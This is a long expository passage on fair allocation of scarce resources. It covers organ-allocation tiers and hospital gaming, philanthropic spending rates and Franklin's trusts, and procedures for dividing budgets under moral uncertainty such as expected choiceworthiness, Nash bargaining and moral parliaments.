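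In 2008, Oregon had money to add about 10,000 poor adults to its public health insurance program, but around 90,000 signed up, so the state held a lottery. Winners could apply for their whole household, which gave people in larger households better odds. Only about three in ten of those selected ended up with insurance, because many didn't return the forms or earned too much to qualify. Even with a fair draw, people who struggled with paperwork were at a disadvantage. The lottery also let economists compare winners with losers, as in a medical trial. They found that insurance reduced depression and medical debt but detected no clear effect on blood pressure.

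American organ allocation has mostly relied on points or tiers, both of which combine several principles. In a points system, the allocator decides how much each principle counts relative to the others. If each level of urgency earns 10 points and each year of waiting earns 2, one level of urgency counts as much as five years on the list. In a tier system, a patient in a higher tier goes ahead of everyone below, however long the others have waited. Moving up a tier is therefore extremely valuable to a patient, and hospitals have some control over which tier a patient is in.

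### How hospitals and companies respond

In October 2018 the American transplant network replaced its three main tiers for adult heart patients with six, to separate the patients closest to death from more stable ones. It defined the tiers largely by treatment. A patient with a balloon pump, a temporary device threaded into the main artery to help the heart, could qualify for the second tier. A patient on high doses of heart drugs usually went into the third, and a stable patient with a permanent implanted pump into the fourth.

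Doctors soon changed their treatments. The share of heart recipients who had a balloon pump while they waited rose from less than a tenth to more than a quarter, and fewer patients received permanent pumps before their transplant. The patients had probably not suddenly become that much sicker.

Some of this use of balloon pumps may have been good medicine. A patient who can expect a heart within weeks may not need major surgery to implant a permanent pump, and deaths on the waiting list fell after the change. Surgeons also owe loyalty to their own patients, and may have used a balloon pump because it was the only way to get them a heart in time. But balloon pumps can cause bleeding and strokes, and if every hospital uses them to gain priority, patients take on that risk without moving ahead of anyone.

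In 2023 the network tightened the rules for the second tier. Hospitals now generally have to show that heart drugs have failed, or explain why a patient can't take them, before a balloon pump qualifies the patient for it. This makes it harder to use the pump to gain priority, but placement in the tier still depends partly on the treatment doctors choose.

The network had made a more thorough change for livers in 2002. Until then, being in intensive care could move a patient up the list. In 2003 the University of Illinois paid $2 million to settle federal claims that its Chicago hospital had put patients in intensive care for that reason. The new rule ranked most adults by a score calculated from blood tests. The economist Jason Snyder found that intensive care use dropped sharply after the switch, especially where several transplant centres competed for the same organs. Blood tests are harder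 to manipulate than the choice of ward, and when a score has many levels, moving up one level helps a patient less.

Drug companies had a similar opportunity when NICE changed its range. NICE's *Rationale for implementation approach* explains that it normally applies new methods only to assessments that start after the change. Under that practice, companies whose drugs were already being assessed might have stalled until April 2026 to get a higher price. NICE decided to apply the new range to assessments in progress as well, and to pause any case that failed under the old range but might pass under the new one. Companies therefore gained nothing by stalling, but the NHS will pay the higher prices sooner.

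## How much to spend now and how much to keep

The example fund's trustees have decided to put $40 million into option C and $60 million into option B, but they don't have to spend it this year. If they invest $1 million for ten years at 5 percent above inflation, it grows to $1.63 million. If the price of averting a death under option B stays at $50,000, that would avert about 33 deaths instead of 20. If the price also rises by 5 percent a year, the money would avert about 20 deaths whether they spend it now or wait.

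When to spend is a separate choice from what to spend on. Option C means spending money now for a benefit in fifty years, whereas keeping money means spending it later, perhaps on something nobody has thought of yet. A trustee who cares a great deal about the people of 2076 may still want to spend everything today if C is the best way to help them.

### The optimal spending rate

Suppose a fund earns a return of R a year after inflation and is the only funder of its cause. Let ρ be pure time preference, and let η be how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as the fund spends more in one year. In earlier sections η described a person's income, but here it describes a year's grants, so a fund that soon runs out of good projects has a high η. The share of the fund to spend each year is

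(ρ + (η − 1)R) / η

Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, proves that this is the best rate whenever it is above zero. Under the best plan, moving a dollar from one year to another can't do more good. A dollar kept for t years grows to e^(Rt) dollars, but their benefit is multiplied by e^(−ρt), and each dollar does less good if the fund is spending more by then. These effects cancel out only if spending grows at a rate of (R − ρ)/η a year. A fund that spends a constant share of its assets grows at R minus that share, and so does its spending. The share must therefore be R − (R − ρ)/η, which is the formula above.

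With R at 5 percent, ρ at 1 percent and η at 1.5, the rate is (1 + 0.5 × 5) ÷ 1.5, or 2.3 percent. The example fund would spend $2.3 million in its first year, and its assets and spending would then grow by about 2.7 percent a year. After fifty years the fund would give away about $8.7 million a year.

At η = 1 the return cancels out and the spending rate equals ρ. If the trustees also set ρ at zero, as Ramsey and Sidgwick would have wanted, the spending rate is zero, so the fund never helps anyone.

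A plan that spends 1 percent of its assets a year gives away half as much at first as one that spends 2 percent, but its assets grow faster, and after about 69 years it gives away more every year. If later giving isn't discounted, those endless later years outweigh the first 69. By the same reasoning, half a percent beats 1 percent, although its annual giving takes about 139 years to pull ahead. As Trammell notes, a lower rate always beats a higher one, but this holds only above zero. A rate of zero is the worst of all because it gives away nothing, so there is no best plan.

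When a formula implies that a charity should never spend its money, at least one of its assumptions is wrong. This one assumes that the fund will last forever, earn a steady return, stay in the hands of people with the same values, and always have equally good things to buy. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* gives reasons to discount other than impatience, including extinction, confiscation, changing values and changing opportunities.

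Each of these adds to ρ. Suppose that each year a fund has a 0.5 percent chance of losing its money to war, fraud or government seizure, and a 0.5 percent chance that new trustees abandon its purpose. Suppose also that an extra dollar does 1 percent less good each year because other funders have taken the best projects. Together these add 2 percent to ρ, so a fund with η = 1 and no pure time preference should spend 2 percent a year. In the earlier example, they raise the spending rate from 2.3 to 3.7 percent.

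The longer a fund grows, the more likely a government is to confiscate it. At 5 percent a year, $1 million becomes about $39 quadrillion in 500 years, far more than everything on Earth is worth, and no government would let a trust grow to anything close to that. American officials were already fighting 500-year trusts in 1961, and Trammell quotes fears at the time that such trusts would "shatter the nation's financial structure".

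Getting the spending rate exactly right may not matter very much. In *Effective Altruism Spending Strategies*, Irlam (2017) modelled several causes and found that the best schedule did 19 to 29 percent more good than spending at a constant rate. That gain is worth having, but giving to poorer recipients can make a much bigger difference. Irlam also warns that such models are only as accurate as their discount rates.

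### The case for patience

The popular argument for waiting is compound interest. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to* introduces the idea with the example of $1,000 growing at 5 percent a year to $17 million in 200 years. Compound interest alone doesn't justify waiting, since the formula already includes the return and still recommends spending something every year.

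Trammell's stronger argument is about other funders, because philanthropists differ in how patient they are. In a survey of the effective altruism community that he cites, 44 percent of 377 respondents reported no pure time preference, and 10 percent reported 5 percent a year or more. When two funders support the same cause, even a slight difference in patience can lead the more patient one to spend nothing until the less patient one has spent everything.

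Suppose the example fund has a ρ of zero and its $100 million is a tenth of the money available for a cause. The other $900 million belongs to a funder with a ρ of 3 percent. With R at 5 percent and η at 1.5, the example fund would spend 1.7 percent a year if it were alone. In Trammell's model, it waits about 70 years, by which time it has $3.4 billion and the other funder has nothing. It waits because the other funder already provides plenty of money in the early years, so an extra dollar does more good later.

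The model leaves out investment risk and assumes that both funders know each other's preferences. With a 1 percent chance each year of losing the fund, it has about even odds of lasting 70 years. The less patient funder gains an advantage by moving first. Knowing that someone else will pay for the later years, it can spend even faster than it would alone.

In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) objects that if a donor gave $10 billion to poor households today, they could put it in an index fund themselves. If they would rather spend it on food or a roof, a donor who waits is overriding their preference. Trammell's paper suggests an answer. People face a risk of dying and temptations to be impatient that an outside donor need not share, so today's households may reasonably save less for the people of 2126 than an impartial donor would. This is a fair answer for a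 donor who counts unborn people as beneficiaries, but a donor who serves only people alive today has little reason to wait that long.

### The case for haste

Saving money to spend later does less good than spending it now if the cost of doing good rises faster than the money grows. At $50,000 per death averted, $1 million would avert 20 deaths today. Invested at 5 percent a year, it would grow to about $11.5 million in fifty years. That would avert about 52 deaths if the cost per death averted rises by 3 percent a year, but only about 12 if it rises by 6 percent. This cost tends to rise as countries get richer, because health services deal with the cheapest problems first.

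Some harms also grow faster than any investment. An outbreak that starts with 100 cases and doubles every week reaches more than 100,000 in ten weeks, so a dollar spent containing it in the first week does far more than a dollar spent in the tenth. Other chances to prevent harm disappear if the fund waits. If it buys option C's stockpiles after the pandemic, they will avert no deaths in it.

But a fund that waits can use what researchers find out in the meantime, so Irlam advises delaying while knowledge is still growing quickly. Some of that knowledge comes from making grants and seeing what happens, though, so somebody has to spend early.

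The Gates Foundation announced in May 2025 that it would close in 2045 because, as Bill Gates wrote, there were "too many urgent problems to solve" for him to hold on to the money, GeekWire reported. According to B360's *Gates Foundation to spend $200 bn through 2045* (2025), the foundation also cited cuts in government aid and advances in artificial intelligence, which it thinks can do a lot for human wellbeing. The AI argument is that grants can achieve more with the technology, which is different from predicting that AI will transform the world by a certain date and leave no time to spend the money afterwards. A funder who believed that prediction could add the risk to ρ. A 5 percent yearly chance that money stops being useful would raise the 2.3 percent rate to 5.7 percent.

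### Franklin's two-hundred-year trusts

Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money at 5 percent interest to young married craftsmen who had finished an apprenticeship. He calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a hundred years. The managers would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another century, by which time it would grow to about £4 million for the city and the state.

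According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *The Franklin Foundation vs. Attorney General* (1960), less than 6 percent of Boston's fund was on loan to craftsmen by 1836, and the managers made no loans after 1886. Lending declined as apprenticeships died out and applicants struggled to find guarantors. The managers had put most of the money with an insurance company instead, and in 1894 the fund held about $431,000. They used $329,000 of it, with later interest and a matching gift from Andrew Carnegie, to found a technical school.

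*Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (Yenawine, 1995) reports that the two trusts together held $6.5 million by 1991, compared with the $36 million Franklin had forecast. Boston's fund had grown by about 4.6 percent a year in its first century and 4 percent in its second. These rates were only slightly below Franklin's 5 percent, but the difference compounded over two hundred years. Prices also rose more than tenfold during the second century, so much of the fund's growth in that period was inflation.

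BenefitsPRO (2017) blames investment restrictions and the involvement of public officials. In the 1950s, Boston's fund grew by 75 percent, while a private fund with few restrictions grew by 285 percent. That was an unusually good decade for shares, so the comparison overstates the private fund's usual advantage. But there will be several such decades over a trust's two centuries, and it will miss the gains from all of them if it can't buy shares.

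In 1958 the Massachusetts legislature tried to end Boston's trust early and give the money to the technical school. The court refused. It held that Franklin had wanted to make a gift to later generations as well as lend to craftsmen, and that the gift could still be made. Nealon (1993) reports that the court eventually awarded nearly $5 million to the city and state, as Franklin had asked. The legislature then passed a law giving the money to the school.

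Philadelphia's share helped build The Franklin Institute, a science museum that opened in 1934. Franklin's money lasted two hundred years and paid for useful things, but hardly any of it went to the loans he cared about. On this evidence, a purpose is more likely to become obsolete than a careful trustee is to lose the money.

### Endowments, payout laws and Norway's oil fund

In 1974 the economist James Tobin called the trustees of an endowed institution "the guardians of the future against the claims of the present". He thought they should treat every generation equally by spending only what the endowment can sustain forever, which is its return after inflation.

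At a 5 percent return, Tobin's principle means spending more than twice as much as the formula's 2.3 percent. The formula makes grants smaller now and larger later, while Tobin's principle keeps them level. Level spending suits a university, which has to pay about the same number of professors every year. It suits a fund for humankind less well, because the fund has no fixed group of beneficiaries.

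American law requires private foundations to give away at least 5 percent of their assets each year, so an American foundation could not legally follow the 2.3 percent plan. Trammell suggests the rule may be meant to keep foundations from outgrowing the economy. If investments return 7 percent and the economy grows by 2 percent, a foundation that pays out 5 percent will grow no faster than the economy. The Carnegie, Rockefeller and Ford foundations have had to meet a payout requirement since 1969, and all three still exist.

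Trammell also shows that a spending minimum can hurt a small, patient funder surrounded by impatient ones almost as much, by the funder's own values, as confiscating its whole fund. The funder has to spend in years when the cause already has plenty of money, which leaves less for the distant years when a dollar would do the most good. Legislators may reasonably care about more than the funder's values, though. Donors get their tax relief when they give to the foundation, so taxpayers pay their part early and may want to see some benefit within their lifetimes.

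Norway saves its oil revenue in a fund that was worth about 490 percent of mainland GDP in 2024, according to the IMF. Under its fiscal guideline, the government may spend the fund's expected real return over time. Officials estimated that return at 4 percent in 2001. As the evidence changed, they kept the guideline but lowered the estimate to 3 percent from the 2018 budget, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026*.

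In a normal year, withdrawals should be well below 3 percent of the fund's value so that the government can spend more in a crisis. Norway's *The Revised National Budget* (2026) puts them at 2.6 percent for 2025 and 2.7 percent for 2026, which leaves little room for that. The fund now pays for about 27 percent of the central government's budget. If it lost 30 percent of its value, the same withdrawal would come to 3.9 percent of what was left, and the government would have to cut services or break its guideline.

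### The Gates Foundation's closing date

The Carnegie, Rockefeller and Ford foundations have kept most of their money so that they can last for generations. The Gates Foundation plans to spend all of its money by 2045. Fortune (2025) reports that the $200 billion it expects to spend by then will come from its $77 billion endowment, investment returns and most of Bill Gates's remaining fortune. The foundation gave away about $100 billion in its first 25 years.

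According to Gates, the foundation's first charter set its closing date several decades after the founders' deaths. He now thinks it can reach its goals sooner, especially if it gives its partners more certainty. He told Fortune that spending faster "allows us to be very ambitious". This could be right about eradicating a disease, since a large effort may eliminate it while a small one has to continue indefinitely. In the formula, η is then low over some range of spending, because the last dollars in that range do as much good as the first. It is too early to judge the results.

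The table applies four rules to the example fund's $100 million, with a steady return of 5 percent.

| Rule | Spending in the first year | Left after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for less patient funders to finish | $0 | $1,147 million |
| Optimal rate at η = 1.5 and ρ = 1% | $2.3 million | $373 million |
| Spend the real return, as Tobin proposed | $5 million | $100 million |
| Spend equal amounts and close after 20 years | $8 million | $0 |

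### Plans that later trustees abandon

A spending plan works only if later trustees follow it. Suppose the trustees count benefits this year in full and benefits in any later year at half. In 2026 they consider a grant that will avert 20 deaths if made in 2036 or 30 if made in 2037. Both dates are in the future, so the scores are 10 and 15, and the trustees plan to wait until 2037. In 2036, the 20 deaths count in full and the 30 still count at half. The scores are now 20 and 15, so the trustees make the grant that year instead.

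The trustees have learned nothing new in those ten years. Economists call such preferences time-inconsistent. A constant yearly discount rate, unlike Britain's falling rates, avoids the problem because the weight of 2036 relative to 2037 is the same from any earlier date.

A board can be inconsistent over time even if each of its members is consistent. If one trustee has a ρ of zero and another has a ρ of 10 percent, they might average the weights these produce. Suppose they must choose between averting 100 deaths in 30 years and 103 deaths in 31 years. Today the options are worth 52.9 and 54.2 on average, so the trustees plan to wait the extra year. Thirty years later the options are worth 100 and 98.3, so they avert the 100 deaths immediately instead. In 2015 the economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved that this is a general problem. As Trammell explains, any method for combining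 different discount rates must either let one person dictate or be time-inconsistent.

New trustees may also have different values. Henry Ford II resigned from the Ford Foundation's board in 1976, complaining that it showed little appreciation for the capitalism that had produced its money. If the chance of such a change is 2 percent a year, a fund has a 64 percent chance of at least one within fifty years.

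But a founder can't easily tell in advance whether a change will be a betrayal or an improvement. The Rockefeller Foundation's trustees supported eugenics institutes in the 1920s, and fortunately they could not bind their successors to continue.

Jaag (2026), in *Organizational Lifespan as Commitment*, works out when a founder gains by binding later trustees to a fixed rule. If everyone involved shares the founder's aims and the rule doesn't change how anyone behaves, discretion is at least as good as any fixed rule. Later trustees can always do what the rule would have required, and they can also stop if circumstances turn out badly.

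A promise to last forever can help when a foundation depends on effort that a contract can't specify. A manager might spend years building a team and local contacts that will be worthless if the foundation closes. In Jaag's model, a manager who sees a 90 percent chance that the foundation will continue puts in only 90 percent of the effort she would if its survival were certain. The founder may therefore accept the drawbacks of keeping the foundation open in bad times to get better work in good times.

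A fixed closing date helps with the opposite problem of trustees keeping a foundation going for their salaries or prestige. But staff will commit less to an organisation that is about to end. Jaag shows that each arrangement is best under some conditions, but we can't learn from the model how common those conditions are.

Jaag also separates a foundation's lifespan from how fast it spends. A permanent foundation can spend heavily in an emergency, and one with a closing date can save for a large project near the end. A charity with a five-year contract needs its funder to last only those five years.

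### Review dates, amendments and closing dates

Founders can partly bind their successors by giving a rule a review date. Trustees follow the rule until that date and then reconsider it, as British ministers have promised to do with the discount rate every five years. This lets trustees learn without reopening the question whenever the rule becomes inconvenient. The review works better if they write down beforehand what would change their minds. The example fund's trustees might agree to spend faster if the price of averting a child's death rises by more than 5 percent a year.

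An amendment clause states who can change which parts of the rule. A founder could let a simple majority of trustees change estimates, such as the expected return, but require a larger majority or an outside body's consent to change who counts as a beneficiary. Franklin's codicil defined eligible borrowers so narrowly that his managers ran out of them, and it gave the managers no simple way to lend to anyone else.

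Delaying amendments can also deal with time inconsistency. The trustees who gave in to temptation in 2036 had preferred to wait while both dates were still in the future. If changes to the plan took two years to come into force, they could not have brought the grant forward that year. But the delay would also hold them up in a real emergency, so the clause would need an exception. Trustees who want to spend early will then be tempted to call things emergencies.

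A closing date limits how long values can drift and removes the temptation to keep an institution alive for its own sake. It also means the fund can't take opportunities that arise later, including any that future research might uncover. A fund that closes can still help later generations. If the example fund closed in 2045, its trustees could spend $40 million before then on pandemic preparedness for 2076, provided somebody else agreed to maintain the laboratories and stockpiles.

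## Dividing resources when the values are disputed

Trustees who agree on a spending rate and a closing date can still disagree about whether people who aren't born yet count. Suppose the example fund's board has narrowed its dispute to two views. On the present-people view, only people alive today count. To keep the figures simple, suppose that everyone option C would save will be born later. C is then worth nothing on this view, while each $1 million spent on option B averts 20 deaths. On the all-generations view, every death counts equally, whenever it occurs, so $1 million is still worth 20 averted deaths if spent on B and is worth 100 if spent on C.

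The trustees' credence in a view is how likely they think it is to be right. It is 60 percent for the present-people view and 40 percent for the all-generations view. No study of pandemics could settle which view is right, because both are compatible with the same forecasts. Philosophers and funders have proposed several procedures for such cases, which lead to very different budgets.

| Procedure | Share of the $100 million for B | Deaths averted, on the present-people view | Deaths averted, on the all-generations view |
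|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the likelier view | 100% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Weighted bargaining, starting from zero | 75% | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| Divide by credence | 60% | 1,200 | 5,200 |
| Maximise expected value | 0% | 0 | 10,000 |

Following the more likely view is the simplest procedure, but it ignores how much is at stake. Its result also depends on how finely one divides the views, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) note in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. Suppose the present-people view comes in two versions that disagree only about whether pets count, which makes no difference to B or C. If the versions are counted separately, each has 30 percent, so the all-generations view becomes the most likely at 40 percent and all the money moves to C.

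### Expected choiceworthiness

The last row of the table uses the most popular procedure among philosophers, according to *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025). An option's choiceworthiness on a view is the strength of the reasons that view gives for choosing it. The allocator multiplies each option's choiceworthiness on each view by the credence in that view, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. B scores 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 20 = 20, and C scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40. C gets the whole budget, although the trustees think it is probably worthless.

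William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defended this rule in a 2020 book by analogy with uncertainty about facts. If a stockpile of vaccines had a 40 percent chance of working, the trustees would multiply its benefit by 0.4. It seems odd to treat a 40 percent chance that the beneficiaries matter morally any differently.

Kaczmarek and his co-authors reply that a gambler can measure every outcome in dollars, whereas moral views may have no common unit. Some people think breaking a promise is simply forbidden, and others think it is bad only to the extent that it makes someone worse off. Nobody knows how many averted deaths on the second view equal one forbidden act on the first.

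The fund's figures assume that preventing a death is worth the same on both views. If saving a living person mattered three times as much on the present-people view as on the all-generations view, B would score 44 and C would still score 40.

One remedy is to rescale the views so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same on each. B then scores 1 on the present-people view and 0 on the all-generations view, C scores the reverse, and B wins by 0.6 to 0.4. But the result now depends on which other options are listed. Suppose we add an option D, worth −100 on the present-people view and 0 on the all-generations view, which makes it the worst option on both. The gap between B and C is now only a sixth of the present-people scale but four fifths of the all-generations scale, so C wins, even though nobody would fund D. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest ignoring options like D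 when setting the scales.

Without such an adjustment, the view with the largest stakes tends to determine the allocation. Even if the trustees had only 1 percent credence in the all-generations view, C would get the whole budget as long as its value on that view exceeded 2,000. The same problem arises with tiny probabilities of vast benefits, but here the uncertainty is about values.

### Worldview diversification

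Coefficient Giving has to choose between causes whose value depends almost entirely on how such disputes are settled. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), for example, Holden Karnofsky estimated that campaigns against caging hens did 10,000 times as much good per dollar as malaria nets if you value a year of a hen's life as much as a year of a human's, and no good if you think hens can't suffer.

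Karnofsky, who then ran the organisation, proposed putting substantial money behind each worldview that its staff found highly plausible. He defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs about values, facts and methods that favours a certain kind of giving. One of his arguments was about diminishing returns. Suppose there are ten worldviews, $10 million does five units of good in the best one and one unit in each of the others, and spending ten times as much on any worldview only doubles the good it does. Putting all $100 million into the best worldview yields 10 units, while an equal split yields 14.

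That argument works only when the worldviews are of roughly similar value. If the best did 10,000 times as much good as the others, as in the hen example, concentrating the money would yield 20,000 units and splitting it would yield 10,009. Karnofsky's other main argument is about fairness. People with different values who didn't yet know which of them would be rich might agree that whoever got the money should spend some of it on the others' causes. With the same diminishing returns, the rich one would give up at most half of what they could have achieved by their own values, and the others would gain far more. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets together and agree to split any winnings. But the friends actually made a deal, and it is less clear why a funder should keep an agreement that people would have made but never did.

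Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* now lists four worldviews, which focus on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and animals. The organisation generally divides money among them based on how credible it finds each one. It has no precise formula, and it accepts that this approach won't do the most good by any single standard.

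Coefficient Giving's grants for AI safety rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and were on course to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In July 2026 it also increased that year's allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) attributes the increase mostly to Coefficient Giving's expectation that more money will be available later, which led it to halve its bar for health grants to about 1,000.

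An outsider therefore can't tell from the totals how credible the organisation finds each worldview, or whether its opinion has changed. Its leaders also disagree about the GiveWell grants. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, sees them as a modestly valuable extra form of diversification, while his colleague Otis Reid thinks the funding bar already covers that benefit. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that staff try to equalise the good done by the last dollar within causes and sometimes across them. Doing that across worldviews would require a common scale, which the organisation doubts exists.

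### Bargaining between views

Dividing money by credence can also waste it. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, a donor is equally torn between the view that it is good to create happy people and the view that it is wrong to create anyone. If she splits her money between a fertility program and a contraception program, the two cancel out. On both views, malaria nets would have been better than nothing. Suppose that on each view the better of the two programs is worth 10, the other is worth −10 and nets are worth 3. The split is then worth 0 on both views, while nets are worth 3.

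Two people with these views would probably have made a deal. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that people in such negotiations choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains, each measured against what that person would get without a deal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply this to moral views by imagining a negotiator for each. They raise each negotiator's gain to the power of the credence in that view before multiplying, so likelier views have more influence.

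For the example fund, let b be the share of the budget that goes to B, and suppose that the fund spends nothing if the negotiators fail to agree. Per $1 million, the present-people negotiator gains 20b. The all-generations negotiator gains 20b from B and 100(1 − b) from C, which comes to 100 − 80b. The best agreement maximises

(20b)^0.6 × (100 − 80b)^0.4

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is largest where its slope is zero:

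0.6 / b = (0.4 × 80) / (100 − 80b)

Multiplying out gives 60 − 48b = 32b, so b = 60/80, or 75 percent. B gets more than 60 percent because the all-generations negotiator values it too, so she recovers a fifth of what she loses when money moves from C to B.

This method needs no common unit. If we multiply every all-generations figure by a million, b doesn't change. If we raise only the value of C, b falls towards 60 percent but never goes below it, so a view with enormous stakes can't take over the budget.

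The weak point of bargaining between moral views is the assumption about what happens without an agreement. When wage talks fail, the result may be a strike, but nothing real happens when imagined talks between moral views fail. The allocator therefore has to choose which outcome to assume, and that choice can determine the whole budget.

| If the negotiators fail to agree | B's share after bargaining |
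|---|---|
| The fund spends nothing | 75% |
| Each negotiator gets whichever of B and C is worse on their view | 60% |
| Each negotiator spends a share equal to the credence in their view | 60% |
| The fund keeps spending everything on B | 100% |
| The fund keeps spending everything on C | 0% |

Kaczmarek and colleagues favour letting each negotiator spend their own share. The budget is then divided in proportion to credence unless some deal would benefit everyone, as the malaria nets do. This combination is attractive, but it assumes that credence in a view creates something like a property right over part of the budget, which a defender of expected choiceworthiness would deny.

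The answer also depends on which decisions the negotiators discuss together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine someone who must decide whether to kill one person to save two, and whether to give $1 million to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. The grant matters much more on one view, and the killing on the other. If the negotiators discuss both decisions together, each gives way on the one that matters less to them, and both score 9 out of a possible 10. If they discuss the decisions separately, a coin toss settles each one, and both negotiators average zero.

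Kaczmarek and colleagues would group together all the decisions a person can make at one time. That works for this year's budget, but it is less clear whether the trustees should also bargain now over the budgets for the next twenty years.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object that, when value rises in proportion to spending, the method counts giving 60 percent of the money to one cause as exactly as good as giving that cause a 60 percent chance of getting all of it. Most donors who want to split their money would not be equally happy to toss a weighted coin. In 2019 the two philosophers tentatively judged bargaining worse than a rescaled version of expected choiceworthiness, but they left the question open in the paper as published in 2024.

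### The moral parliament

Nick Bostrom suggested in a 2009 blog post, drawing on work with Toby Ord, that someone torn between moral views should imagine a parliament. Each view gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the delegates negotiate and vote. With simple majority voting, the fund's 60 delegates for the present-people view would put everything into B and could ignore the other 40.

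Bostrom's solution was to have the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. This would give the majority a reason to offer concessions. The option with the most votes would in fact always win, so the system relies on the delegates being wrong about how the winner is chosen.

Rethink Priorities has built an online Moral Parliament Tool that divides a budget among charitable projects. Users decide how many delegates each worldview gets and which procedure the parliament follows. When the researchers based the delegates on a survey of effective altruists, no single portfolio was clearly best. The recommended division changed dramatically with the procedure and also depended heavily on factual assumptions.

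They also considered a parliament that sets moral weights for GiveWell, in which some delegates place an enormous value on saving lives, as many of the people IDinsight surveyed did. If the parliament takes the median weight, the result is the same whether these delegates value a life at 500 doublings of income or at infinity. If it takes the average, a single delegate who answers "infinity" decides the result. Minimax, which avoids the worst loss to any one worldview, could also give such delegates much more influence than the median does.

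Trustees can use a parliament to see how much their conclusion depends on the procedure, but they still have to choose the procedure themselves. If they vote on that choice, they need a rule for counting those votes.

### Claims that a small share can satisfy

So far, more money for B has always meant less for C, and both sides have wanted as much as they could get. But some claims are satiable, which means that resources beyond a certain amount add nothing. Suppose one trustee cares only that the fund keeps a promise to rebuild a clinic for $2 million. Dividing by credence might set aside $20 million for this trustee's view, but spending $2 million would fully satisfy the trustee and leave 98 percent of the budget for everyone else.

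Writers on the long-term future think this could work on an enormous scale. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated that spacecraft travelling at half the speed of light could eventually reach about 6 × 10^18 stars. In 2021, Carl Shulman and Bostrom considered how humans might share resources with digital minds (conscious software), some of which might get far more welfare than humans from the same resources. They compared giving everything to humans, everything to the digital minds, and 99.99 percent to the digital minds.

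For a total utilitarian, the third policy is 99.99 percent as good as the best one. Shulman and Bostrom thought it might also be more than 90 percent as good as the best one from an ordinary human point of view, because the remaining 0.01 percent of resources would be so large. By Bostrom's figure for reachable stars, that share comes to about 75,000 stars for each person alive today.

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, extend the argument to trade between groups with different moral views. They think only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, and they doubt that everyone will come to agree on what is best. But if some people do, a minority who care about achieving it could bargain for the resources they need. For example, someone who mainly wants a long and comfortable life might sell a claim to distant galaxies for little in return.

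This solution doesn't help when two insatiable views have different aims. If one group wants to fill the galaxies with happy minds and another wants to fill them with works of art, each may regard the other's half as almost wasted. Giving up a small percentage can also mean a large absolute loss. If the future could hold 10^16 lives, a strict total utilitarian who gave up 0.01 percent of it for the sake of peace would be sacrificing a trillion lives.

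Some moral claims are about what other people do. Someone who believes that nobody should create minds that suffer will not be satisfied by banning the practice in one region of space. A group could also threaten to create such minds unless it gets a larger share, and Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that threats and extortion could cancel or reverse the gains from trade. Future people and animals also have no bargaining power.

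Today's allocators rarely have enough money for the argument to apply. If the example fund spent its whole $100 million on option A, it would double the incomes of 200,000 people for one year, and most poor households would get nothing.

### Fair procedure instead of a formula

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin took a different approach in 1997, after studying how American health insurers decided which new treatments to cover. They argued that fair-minded people will go on disagreeing about how to ration care, and that no principle they all accept is precise enough to settle the hard cases. A decision can still be legitimate if the people who make it follow a fair process. Daniels and Sabin called their standard accountability for reasonableness, and it has four conditions:

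- Publicity: the decision-makers publish their decisions and the reasons for them.
- Relevance: fair-minded people would accept those reasons as relevant to meeting people's needs with limited resources.
- Appeals: people can challenge a decision, and the decision-makers revise it if new evidence or arguments justify a change.
- Enforcement: somebody makes sure that the decision-makers meet the other three conditions.

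NICE has cited this standard in its guidance on value judgements. It publishes the reasoning behind its recommendations, and companies and patient groups can appeal. Ministers were less open when they raised NICE's threshold without publishing their full modelling.

The fund's trustees could meet the conditions by explaining why they chose a 60–40 split and inviting objections. They could not defend a grant by saying that the chairman's brother runs the laboratory. But they could also meet the conditions while giving everything to B, or everything to C, because fair-minded people accept the reasons for both. Daniels and Sabin would say that the losing side then has grounds to accept the decision as legitimate, even if it thinks the decision is wrong. Critics answer that this leaves the hardest question to whoever runs the process, and that "fair-minded" can become a label for people who already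 accept the kinds of reasons on offer.

Participatory budgeting gives the people affected a more direct role. In 1989 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre began inviting residents to yearly assemblies, where they ranked needs such as sewers, paving and housing and elected delegates to negotiate the details. The city still divided investment between districts by formula, using a points system that combined residents' rankings, each district's population and how badly it lacked the service. Delegates could revise the rules from year to year.

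Many other Brazilian cities copied the idea. The economist Sónia Gonçalves compared municipalities with and without participatory budgeting between 1990 and 2004. Those that adopted it spent about two to three percentage points more of their budgets on health and sanitation, and had roughly one or two fewer infant deaths per 1,000. Cities chose whether to take part, so mayors who already wanted to help poor neighbourhoods may explain some of the difference. Still, this is better evidence than most procedures in this field have, because it measures what happened to people and not only whether participants felt the process was fair.

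In Porto Alegre, the residents who needed sewers could attend the assembly and ask for them. The young children option B would save can't attend a trustees' meeting, though their parents could. The people option C would save haven't been born, so somebody else would have to speak for them, and the trustees would first have to decide how many votes to give that person.

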